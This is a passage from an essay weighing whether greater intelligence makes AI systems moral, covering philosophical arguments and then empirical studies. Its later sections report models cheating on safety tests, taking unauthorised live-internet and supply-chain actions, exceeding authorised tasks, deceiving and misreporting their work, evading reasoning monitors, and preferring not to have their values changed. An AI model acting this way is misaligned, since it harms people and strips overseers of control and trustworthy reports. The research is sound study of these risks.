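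The joint argument therefore uses "know" in two senses. Intelligence may well guarantee that a machine can answer moral questions correctly, but the professor can do that too. Internalism guarantees a motive only for agents who judge sincerely, and nothing has shown that intelligence makes anyone sincere.

Many internalists hold weaker views, which support the argument even less. Some think the link to motivation holds only for people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters. Others accept that stronger desires can outweigh the moral motive. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as requiring only "at least a minimal motivation", and a strong desire for paperclips could easily outweigh a minimal motive not to kill.

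| View of moral judgement | How its supporters could describe an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills |
|---|---|
| Strong internalism | It does not sincerely judge killing to be wrong |
| Internalism with a motive that other desires can outweigh | It may be sincere, but it wants something else more |
| Internalism for normal or rational agents only | It may be sincere, but it is not normal or not rational |
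| Externalism | It may be sincere and simply not care |

*Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* discusses a mild form of the problem, which philosophy teachers see every year in students who read Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give much more to famine relief. It grants that the gap between the students' beliefs and their behaviour seems to support externalism, but points out that people typically do act on their considered moral judgements. Both observations are fair, but neither is much evidence about how a mind that didn't grow up among people would behave.

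### Answers to Dung

*Motivational Internalism and Amoralism* (2013) argues that stories about amoralists rely on hidden assumptions that an internalist has no reason to accept. This may answer the amoralist objection to internalism, but it doesn't affect Dung, who grants strong internalism for the sake of argument.

A realist has a better answer. If there are moral truths, and the paperclip machine never makes a sincere moral judgement, then it doesn't know something that ordinary people know. But a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in virtually every domain, so either the machine makes sincere moral judgements or it isn't a superintelligence.

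Refusing to call a machine superintelligent because it lacks moral knowledge does not make anyone safer. For this answer to matter, the realist would have to show that such a machine would also be worse at engineering, persuasion or strategy.

Dung's argument is weak where it claims that, on every internalist account, the reason amoralists make no genuine moral judgements has nothing to do with their intelligence. One of those accounts is that they lack competence with moral terms, which seems like a failing that a superintelligence would not have. Dung could respond that competence with moral terms, like competence with colour terms, may require more than intelligence. A colour-blind scientist can learn everything about wavelengths and use an instrument to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, but there may still be something about red that she doesn't know, and becoming more intelligent won't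 give her that knowledge.

Dung's paper seems to have received no direct published reply, but some later work covers the same ground. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. By assuming a "genuine" moral agent, the argument excludes the amoralist, so it doesn't show whether an intelligent machine would be a genuine moral agent. The paper also observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and so deserve praise and blame. An AI that was a moral agent in this sense could break them too.

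*Meta-ethics and AI* separates moral intentions from moral motives. It holds that an AI could have moral intentions without any of the feelings or desires that push people to act, and so could have an ethics of its own whether or not internalism is true. Someone would still have to explain where the good intentions came from.

### How children learn

People who expect intelligence to bring morality are often thinking of history rather than metaethics. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Nazis began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, so many of the physicists who left had little choice. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were also enthusiastic supporters of Hitler.

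Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suspects that engineers can't add ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part, because the abilities that make a mind good at learning about the world share a basis with those that make it respond well to ethical considerations. If ethics were a separate part, engineers could also remove it without impairing the intelligence.

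His model is the human infant. Nothing matters more to her than the people around her, so she has to learn to predict them by working out what they want and believe, even when it differs from what she does. She also has to trust them before she has evidence that they are reliable, because if she trusted no one she couldn't get that evidence. In their second year, infants try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, even without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children resist an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or unduly harmful, and can give that as their reason.

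Railton finds that adults' moral intuitions draw on the same skills. He asked his students about a runaway trolley about to kill five workers. In one version, they could beckon to a man across the track, who would step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60% and 70% said they should not. In another version, they could wave the five workers to safety, but a sixth man would see the wave, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% said they should wave. Both acts save five people and lead one man to his death, but most students said they would trust a roommate less if they learned he had beckoned, and not if he had waved. Railton suggests that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive, but they fit his view that moral judgement relies on a general ability to understand people.

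Railton argues that a lack of ethical response damages the rest of the mind, and he uses psychopathy as evidence. In the research he cites, psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others, so they have trouble keeping to long-term plans.

Dung answers that understanding is not motivation. A superintelligence could be the best moral reasoner in the world and still care only about paperclips.

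This is a little hasty, because Railton discusses how minds respond to ethical considerations as well as how they detect them. But his account of artificial empathy contains the gap that Dung describes. Railton writes that a machine could have such empathy if it became skilled at modelling other people's inner states and could also give their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. The machine needs the modelling to predict people, but only the weight makes it benevolent. A confidence trickster, for example, can model people well without giving their goals any intrinsic weight.

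Research on psychopathy doesn't show that knowing what is right leads to doing it either. It describes people with poor attention, impulse control and foresight. A superintelligence would by definition have none of these flaws, so these people are very different from a callous machine with perfect self-control. The nearest human equivalent to such a machine is the Machiavellian type, and Railton accepts that such people can be intelligent and successful for a long time.

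Railton replies that people who exploit trust whenever it pays live off a community they could never have built. No known society consists mainly of such people, and a group of them would discover very little. Self-driving cars that share their data will learn faster than a fleet in which each car keeps its data to itself for its own advantage. This is true, but a machine that can copy itself could form a research community from its copies, which could all trust one another without caring about people. Railton himself mentions that social learning has a dark side, since infants come to favour those they see as their own group.

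### What Railton's argument makes more likely

Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so his view is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. He may still be right that machines brought up in a certain way would tend to develop both ability and concern for others. The benefit could be large, but it depends on how people build the machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that machines that learn by working alongside people have a 60% chance of acquiring good goals, and other machines have a 20% chance. If developers used the cooperative method half the time, the overall chance would be 40%. If they never used it, the chance would be 20% even if Railton were right.

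Watching people cooperate is probably not enough to make a system cooperate. A child who cheats loses her playmates, but a system that only predicts recordings of children faces no such consequence when it correctly predicts the cheating. Railton suggests making machines apprentices and partners in shared tasks, though he says he has no expertise in how artificial ethical learning might work. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) proposes that developers build self-awareness and empathy into a superintelligence from the beginning, so that altruism develops along with its other abilities, but if developers have to build in empathy, intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

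Dung explains that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, somebody would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks that current methods suggest otherwise. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to maximise almost any reward they choose, as long as it isn't too rare. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles indefinitely, collecting points and ignoring the game.

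But a video game is narrow, and Dung leaves it open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system with the full range of real-world abilities. If they couldn't, having those abilities would limit which goals a system could have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly objects that decision theory simply assumes an agent's knowledge and utilities are independent. Railton's infant may be an example of a limit, since she would learn almost nothing without curiosity and some initial trust. Neither amounts to concern for others, since a spy can be curious and trust his own eyes. But if research found that some form of concern was also necessary for learning, it would seriously undermine the thesis.

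### Working out what a goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins by observing that the machine's goal, "maximise paperclips", is very unclear. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also doesn't specify whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the machine becomes much less dangerous.

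Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal is. Petersen sees a difficulty here, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a reason to correct its final goal, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which must have been the final one all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

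His solution is that the machine can aim for coherence, adjusting its goals, plans and beliefs until they fit together and treating none of them as fixed. People seem to do this too. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, it is hard to say whether he changed his final goal or found out what his vague wish for happiness required.

Coherence also has to hold over time. Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Since she knows she will try to cancel that day, she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

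A program can split, merge and copy itself, so "future self" has no sharp meaning for software. A coherent machine would therefore cooperate with any successor that carried on its goal. Petersen extends this idea to the machine's predecessors, its designers, whose wishes help to settle what its goal is. They wanted paperclips that hold paper. Even if the designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge on an office supply store, she got her goals partly from other people, who got theirs from others. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

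The argument is doubtful where it moves from successors to predecessors. A machine has an obvious reason to cooperate with its successors, because they will decide whether its goal succeeds, but this gives it no reason to serve its predecessors, whose part in its plans is over. A man who learns that his parents had children so that someone would run the farm can still go to sea without any incoherence. The machine could also interpret "paperclip" in whichever way was easiest to satisfy.

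Coherence alone doesn't make an agent good. Petersen cites a philosopher's example of a coherent Caligula who seeks as much suffering as possible, and so he needs the machine's predecessors to supply the ethics. He also allows that some goals may be simple enough to need no learning. He writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if engineers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and that goal were enough to produce a superintelligence.

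He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary of the argument has six steps. If they were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 82% to give that figure, so he must find most of them quite convincing. That seems to give the backward step too much credit. But a machine whose designers had made their intentions the standard for interpreting its goal would reason much as Petersen describes, without having to arrive at that standard by itself.

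### Feeling what others feel

Petersen uses agents' plans to blur the line between one agent and another, while the philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, uses their feelings. A sociopath knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care. Pearce regards this as a kind of ignorance, because the sociopath doesn't adequately grasp what the suffering is like for them.

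People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see somebody touch another person. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence that has a vastly extended form of this ability and understands every creature's experience better than the creature does. He argues that it couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel the pain as its own.

The disputed premise is that fully understanding somebody's pain includes a motive to relieve it. People can lack that motive even when the pain is their own. After certain kinds of brain damage, some people report feeling pain but not minding it, a condition called pain asymbolia. Pearce could say that they don't fully feel it, but that would be the strong internalist's argument, and an AI with slightly less than full understanding might still be brilliant at everything else.

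Feeling another's pain might also lead to the wrong motive. A machine that helped people only to stop its own pain would not be benevolent. It could also stop the pain without helping anyone, by switching the sense off, just as a nurse who felt every patient's pain as sharply as her own might ask for a transfer to the records office. Pearce's answer is that the belief that the world centres on oneself is a delusion that evolution favoured, and that a mind free of it would make no distinction between ending its own pain and ending yours. His conclusion depends on this controversial claim about what selves are.

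A reader of Pearce's piece objected that humans get empathy by using the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others, and that a superintelligence need not work that way. A respondent on the same page conceded that an AI with no feelings could "take over the world", but reserved the term "full-spectrum" for minds that understand every point of view. Pearce largely agrees. He thinks an unconscious digital system might convert all matter into bliss or misery without knowing what it was doing. So even if his argument holds for systems that have feelings, it gives no reassurance about powerful systems that lack them.

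He may also be too pessimistic about machines without feelings. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a moral person has an effective desire to act on principles of justice. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that Rawls's theory can't require feelings for such a desire, because it has to stay neutral between reasonable accounts of desire, and some of those don't require feelings. This doesn't show that any actual machine wants to be just. Railton compares machines with governments and companies, which have no feelings of their own but can keep agreements and follow norms.

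### Whether a moral machine would be good for humans

Pearce doesn't expect his superintelligence to be especially fond of humans. He finds it unclear why a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to keep existing in their present form.

Häggström discusses a worse case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose moral realism is true and the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, under which everyone should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine that obeyed it would convert as much matter as it could into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains fall far short of that rate, so the machine would convert our matter too. It would be benevolent in the sense that its final goal was the welfare of others, but it would maximise the total and give no special weight to the people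 alive now.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the accessible universe is turned into hedonium, "everything except a small preserve", such as the Milky Way. People and animals could flourish in the preserve for billions of years, while about a hundred billion other galaxies were used for pleasure. The preserve would take up roughly one part in a hundred billion of the total.

A strict hedonistic utilitarian would refuse to set aside even this small reserve for humans, because one galaxy of hedonium would contain far more pleasure than any human civilisation. People could insist on the reserve only if they could choose the machine's values, and they would have no such choice if knowing the moral truth compelled every superintelligence to act on it. In this case, humans would be better off if the joint argument failed.

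Dung remarks that if human extinction really were the morally good outcome, people probably ought not to resist it, but this is less obvious than it seems. A healthy man may resist a surgeon who would kill him to save five patients with his organs, even if he agrees that five lives are more than one, and his resistance is justified under many moral theories. If the true morality allows people to protect themselves, it may also forbid the machine to kill them, but nobody can be sure of this in advance.

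Other moral theories would have milder results. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers AIs that follow something like Kant's ethics. They would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them, but would not necessarily care whether people flourished. We would be safe from such machines, but they might not help us in a famine. According to the same paper, the arguments for moral realism are "certainly not enough to stake the future of humanity on", and the disagreement among moral theories makes relying on those arguments look even riskier.

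### If reflection leads to a few possible goals

Reflection might narrow down a machine's goals without leading every machine to the same one. This is the middle case in the picture that Häggström took from Armstrong, in which a machine's changing goal follows a path to some resting place. The Tall Order allows only one resting place, the goal that morality prescribes, while the orthogonality thesis allows almost any. (A machine's goal might also keep changing forever.)

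Each resting place would have a basin of attraction, meaning all the starting points that lead to it. Starting points that are close together can lead to different resting places, just as raindrops that land a metre apart on either side of a mountain ridge may flow into different rivers.

A made-up rule shows how this might work for goals. Let w be the weight that a machine gives to human welfare, from 0 for no weight to 1 for full weight, and suppose that each round of reflection replaces w with 3w² − 2w³. A machine that starts at 0.60 moves to about 0.65, then 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. One that starts at 0.40 moves to about 0.35, then 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. The dividing point is 0.50, where the weight stays the same. Machines that start above it end up close to 1, and those that start below it end up close to 0.

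Both machines reflect in exactly the same way, but the second began with slightly less concern for people, and only the first grows kinder as it reflects. Reflection alone therefore does not make machines kind, though an observer who saw only the first machine could easily conclude that it does. Greater intelligence might only make each machine reach its own end point sooner.

Häggström notes that even the Tall Order could allow several goals to survive reflection, if the true morality left some choices open. Nobody knows how many such goals there are, if any. The example of the coherent Caligula suggests that at least one of them might be terrible, since a goal can survive reflection without being good.

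If the middle possibility is correct, designers would need to start the machine on the right side of the ridge, with some margin for error, but they wouldn't have to specify human values perfectly. Under the made-up rule, a designer who could measure w only to within 0.1 should not rely on a reading of 0.55, because the true value might be 0.45.

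## What has been observed as AI systems became more capable

Nobody has yet observed a machine reflect on its final goal until it settled on a better or worse one. But researchers can compare existing AI systems, some far more capable than others, and check whether the more capable ones behave better. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

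### What would count as evidence

The ideal experiment would compare the behaviour of two models that differ only in capability. Nobody has managed this, because successive models also differ in training. The newer model has usually learned from different text and had different safety training, partly because its developers tried to fix the older model's faults. Any improvement in behaviour may therefore come from those fixes rather than from greater capability, and any decline may come from a badly chosen reward.

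Some comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of capability on conduct. Researchers can compare models from one family, which share a developer and much of their design. In some models, they can also switch on and off a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers can also retrain a model in a way that adds little to its abilities and see whether its conduct changes anyway.

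A model that can identify the right answer to a moral question may not give that answer, or may give it and not act on it. Suppose a language model takes over the hospital's antivenom orders. In a multiple-choice test, it identifies falsifying the shortage record as wrong. When an administrator insists that every hospital does it, the model agrees with him. We can't tell from the test or the conversation whether the model would falsify the record itself if it had a target to meet and nobody was watching.

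### Moral knowledge

By 2024 there was good evidence that moral knowledge improves with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the capability of 26 chat models using twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. Scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, had an 82.2% correlation with capability, about the same as the 81.5% correlation between the maths sections of America's two main college entrance exams. Ren and colleagues worried that developers could pass off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

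Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found a similar trend in a larger group of models. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people around the world made millions of choices about whom to spare when a self-driving car must kill somebody. Takemoto gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, varying nine factors such as the victims' age, number and social status. The models ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Takemoto measured how far each model's weighting of the nine factors was from the average human's.

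The distance shrank slowly, by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size, so a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve it. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Reasoning models came closer to human preferences than other models did, especially among smaller models. After allowing for size, Takemoto found no detectable effect of a later release date, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

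A model can agree with the average person and still be wrong. The Moral Machine's factors include physical fitness and social status, and a model scores well by weighting them as people do. A system that learns from human writing should get better at predicting human opinions as it grows. Takemoto also preferred models already trained to follow instructions, so the trend may partly reflect the care developers take with their largest models.

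Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, such as Dung, can accept all of this, because they don't deny that moral understanding grows with intelligence.

### Giving the right answer to someone who wants another

Ren and colleagues found that the more capable chat models of 2024 tended to know more about morality but also to be more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat the answer the user seemed to prefer. Every test was scored so that a higher number meant safer behaviour, and sycophancy scores had a correlation of −66.8% with capability.

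Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can distinguish pressure towards a right answer from pressure towards a wrong one. They asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then added that experts or most people favoured one of them. On factual questions, the better-informed models were harder to mislead. GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine, gave up a correct factual answer 6.4% of the time and corrected a wrong one 20.9% of the time. On moral questions, the models on average gave up 37.1% of their correct answers and corrected 36.8% of their wrong ones, and the more capable models were no harder to mislead.

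Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure blindly, whichever way it points. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it cannot distinguish a push towards the "right" answer from a push away from it, so the two should succeed about equally often. The questions came from ETHICS, on which Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models do better, so something about the two-answer format may have hidden what these models knew. The study therefore shows that the models were easy to sway, but is poor evidence that they ignored moral knowledge they had.

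Kim and Flanigan also write that misleading pressure worked better on moral questions than on factual ones for all nine models, but their table shows the reverse for two of the smaller Llama models. The smallest changed 67.9% of its correct factual answers and only 11.5% of its correct moral ones.

Models that handle images as well as text show no steady improvement either. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested several ways of getting such models to abandon a moral judgement, and found that larger models were not reliably better at resisting. In the Qwen family, larger models were sometimes more likely to change their moral stance when a user simply denied that they were right. Some newer versions were at least as easy to sway as the ones they replaced.

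*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests more recent models on applying abstract human rights to people's actual lives. It scores the answers of 15 models for qualities such as comprehension and tone, and for the physical and social harm they might do, with higher harm scores meaning safer answers. In three comparisons within model families, safety improved little while the benchmark's Capability score rose substantially.

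| Change of model | Change in Capability score | Change in average harm score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 0.54 higher on Capability than any other model, but its answers were barely safer than those of Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 lower on Capability. No model averaged more than 3.08 for harm, although the best reached 4.41 for comprehension and 4.76 for tone. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and differences of 0.05 or 0.09 may be noise. Still, if skill at answering made models much safer, a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 should have produced a clearer improvement.

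### Doing harm on somebody else's instructions

Ren and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by seeking power and hurting people. The correlation between capability and good conduct in these games was −49.9%, though the models' scores didn't differ much. The more capable models therefore tended to behave slightly worse in the games, even though they tended to be better at recognising wrongdoing in another test.

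*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) reports a similar pattern when someone deliberately tries to make AI systems cause harm. The systems planned trips, wrote financial articles and wrote code. Models that did these tasks better were also more likely to take the harmful actions. This may be partly because sabotage takes skill. A model that can't plan a trip probably can't sabotage one effectively either, so its failure to do harm doesn't mean that it refused.

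A comparison within a single model avoids many of these problems. *EMNLP* (2025) tests models that play a teacher, some with instructions that give the teacher a moral flaw. Switching on the reasoning mode of one model, Qwen3-235B, raised its rate of harmful responses to inappropriate requests in English from 0.00 to 0.56. The paper calls the link between reasoning and harm causal, which seems reasonable for this model because the same model was tested with and without reasoning.

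But this result comes from one model, one role and one kind of request. Developers also train a reasoning mode separately, so even here capability was not the only thing that changed. Reasoning may have helped the model play its role, including the harmful parts. A version with better safety training might have used the extra reasoning to notice that something was wrong.

In both studies, the models complied with harmful requests from someone else. Their compliance counts against the view that capability brings benevolence, because a person who cared about the victims would refuse more often as they understood the requests better. It doesn't show that the models had harmful aims of their own.

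### More consistent preferences

The standard argument that an agent will keep its goal assumes that the agent has a fairly definite one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something like such a goal in 23 language models. They drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

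One sign of inconsistent preferences is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Cycles became rarer as models grew, falling to below 1% in the largest models. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

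The models' preferences partly matched their answers to open questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked such questions, for example which painting to save from a museum fire, more than 60% of the time the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. Larger models also treated some outcomes more consistently as steps towards others. However, these choices were about imaginary situations, and the models did not have to act on them.

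As models got larger, their preferences became more similar. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, models that learned from very different text might not converge, and the similarity may not be the convergence of goals that Armstrong thought unlikely.

Some of the shared preferences were reassuring. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Other preferences were ugly, including some that emerged when Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for one in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny any such preference if asked directly.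 The rates come from fitting curves to thousands of forced choices, and it's hard to know whether GPT-4o would act on them, but they are a good reason not to take a model's stated principles as a full account of its preferences.

Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences change. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models tended to rate such a future lower if the preference was strong, as the argument for goal preservation predicts. The finding concerns stated preferences, and they say it does not show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

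### Less consistent mistakes

A model with a consistent but wrong goal should make consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting models' errors into bias and variance. A clock that is always ten minutes slow has bias, and a clock whose hands jump about has variance. In symbols:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

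Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40, and its error-incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, its total error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 60%, so it is more accurate but more erratic when it goes wrong.

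Hägele and colleagues asked models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, each question at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors became. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were less consistent than the shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

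Model size had mixed effects on the consistency of errors. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

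These results don't necessarily contradict the consistent preferences reported in *Utility Engineering*. A model can rank outcomes consistently when it only has to answer "A" or "B" and still lose track of what it is doing during an hour-long task, as people often do.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks in which the training objective was sound. They acknowledge that when developers specify the objective badly, bias could become the main source of error, because a capable model would pursue the bad objective accurately. The hospital's ordering system made this kind of error when it counted a fine of 1,000 instead of a harm of 5,000. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, as they showed with o4-mini, but not bias. Agents also often can't average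 over attempts, because they can't undo an action and try again.

### Changing a model's conduct by narrow training

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that it could be surprisingly easy to remove a model's good conduct without also damaging its abilities. They retrained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This result would be unexpected if good conduct came with capability.

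According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the retrained version did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the retrained version gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity and sometimes harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in other models. How the bad behaviour spreads remains unclear (Nature Asia, 2026).

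*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B by training it on risky financial data. The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adjusting its internal activity as it writes. They adjusted this activity along a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the model before training it on the financial data.

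| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the financial training | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After it | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| After it, with one kind of steering | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| After it, with another kind of steering | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it was originally, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. So honesty doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a model can tell the truth about a harmful plan without giving it up.

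The retrained models were the same size as before and had learned from the same original text. A little extra training on bad code or bad investments can't have changed their general capability much, yet their conduct changed a great deal. This comes close to demonstrating directly that training can alter conduct while capability stays roughly the same. It also fits the orthogonality thesis, at least for models of this kind, though the change was in their answers, and we should be careful about saying that their final goals changed too.

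These results give some support to Railton's suspicion that ethics isn't a separate part of a mind, since bad conduct in one area spread to others in these models. In Betley's *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version of the work, this effect disappeared when the same insecure code came with an innocent reason, such as a class on computer security. What the model learned apparently depended on the purpose the examples implied. This suggests that the model has a broad, connected grasp of good and bad conduct, which training can turn in either direction.

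The misalignment spreads unevenly, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. Some of the weaknesses therefore seem to have been present already, though an examiner who saw only the original model's good answers would probably have missed them.

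### Cheating and attacks in 2026

The most direct evidence of how models act comes from tests that give them tools and a task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, checked whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, and all five did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

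The three OpenAI models show no steady trend in cheating. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, the differences among the three could easily be chance. All three cheated more than either Anthropic model. This could reflect differences in how the two companies train their models, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's tests went wrong in a more serious way. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards off, took the other two. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

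According to IT Brief UK, the institute explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes its operators had not. That sounds much like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, but there are milder readings. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The institute's technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought everything was part of the exercise, its mistake was partly factual. Still, a careful person would have checked, and a highly capable agent should have been good at checking.

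### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests and worse in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised purchases, in realistic browsing and office settings. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, monitors flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 simulated tasks. However, Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often.

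UK AISI (2026) found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software the target relies on. According to Socket, the simulated targets were people who maintain open-source software.

Some of that difference may be due to skill, because an agent has to notice that an attack is possible before it can try one. Suppose an older model notices the opportunity in 20% of runs and a newer one in 80%, and each attacks in a quarter of the runs where it notices. The older model then attacks in 5% of runs and the newer one in 20%. The newer model is much more dangerous, even though it is no more inclined to take an opportunity it sees. These figures are invented, and Astra may really be more willing to attack.

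Both sets of results can be right because the settings were very different. A model can behave well in an office, where training has covered most of the situations that arise, and badly in a cybersecurity task. A single score for Astra's behaviour would hide this difference, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a single intelligence score hides a machine's particular strengths.

Greater capability can also make good conduct harder to verify. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers had told it to, but saw no sign of it hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. The ability to evade monitors makes a clean record weaker evidence of good conduct, although it doesn't show that a model is inclined to evade them.

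### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

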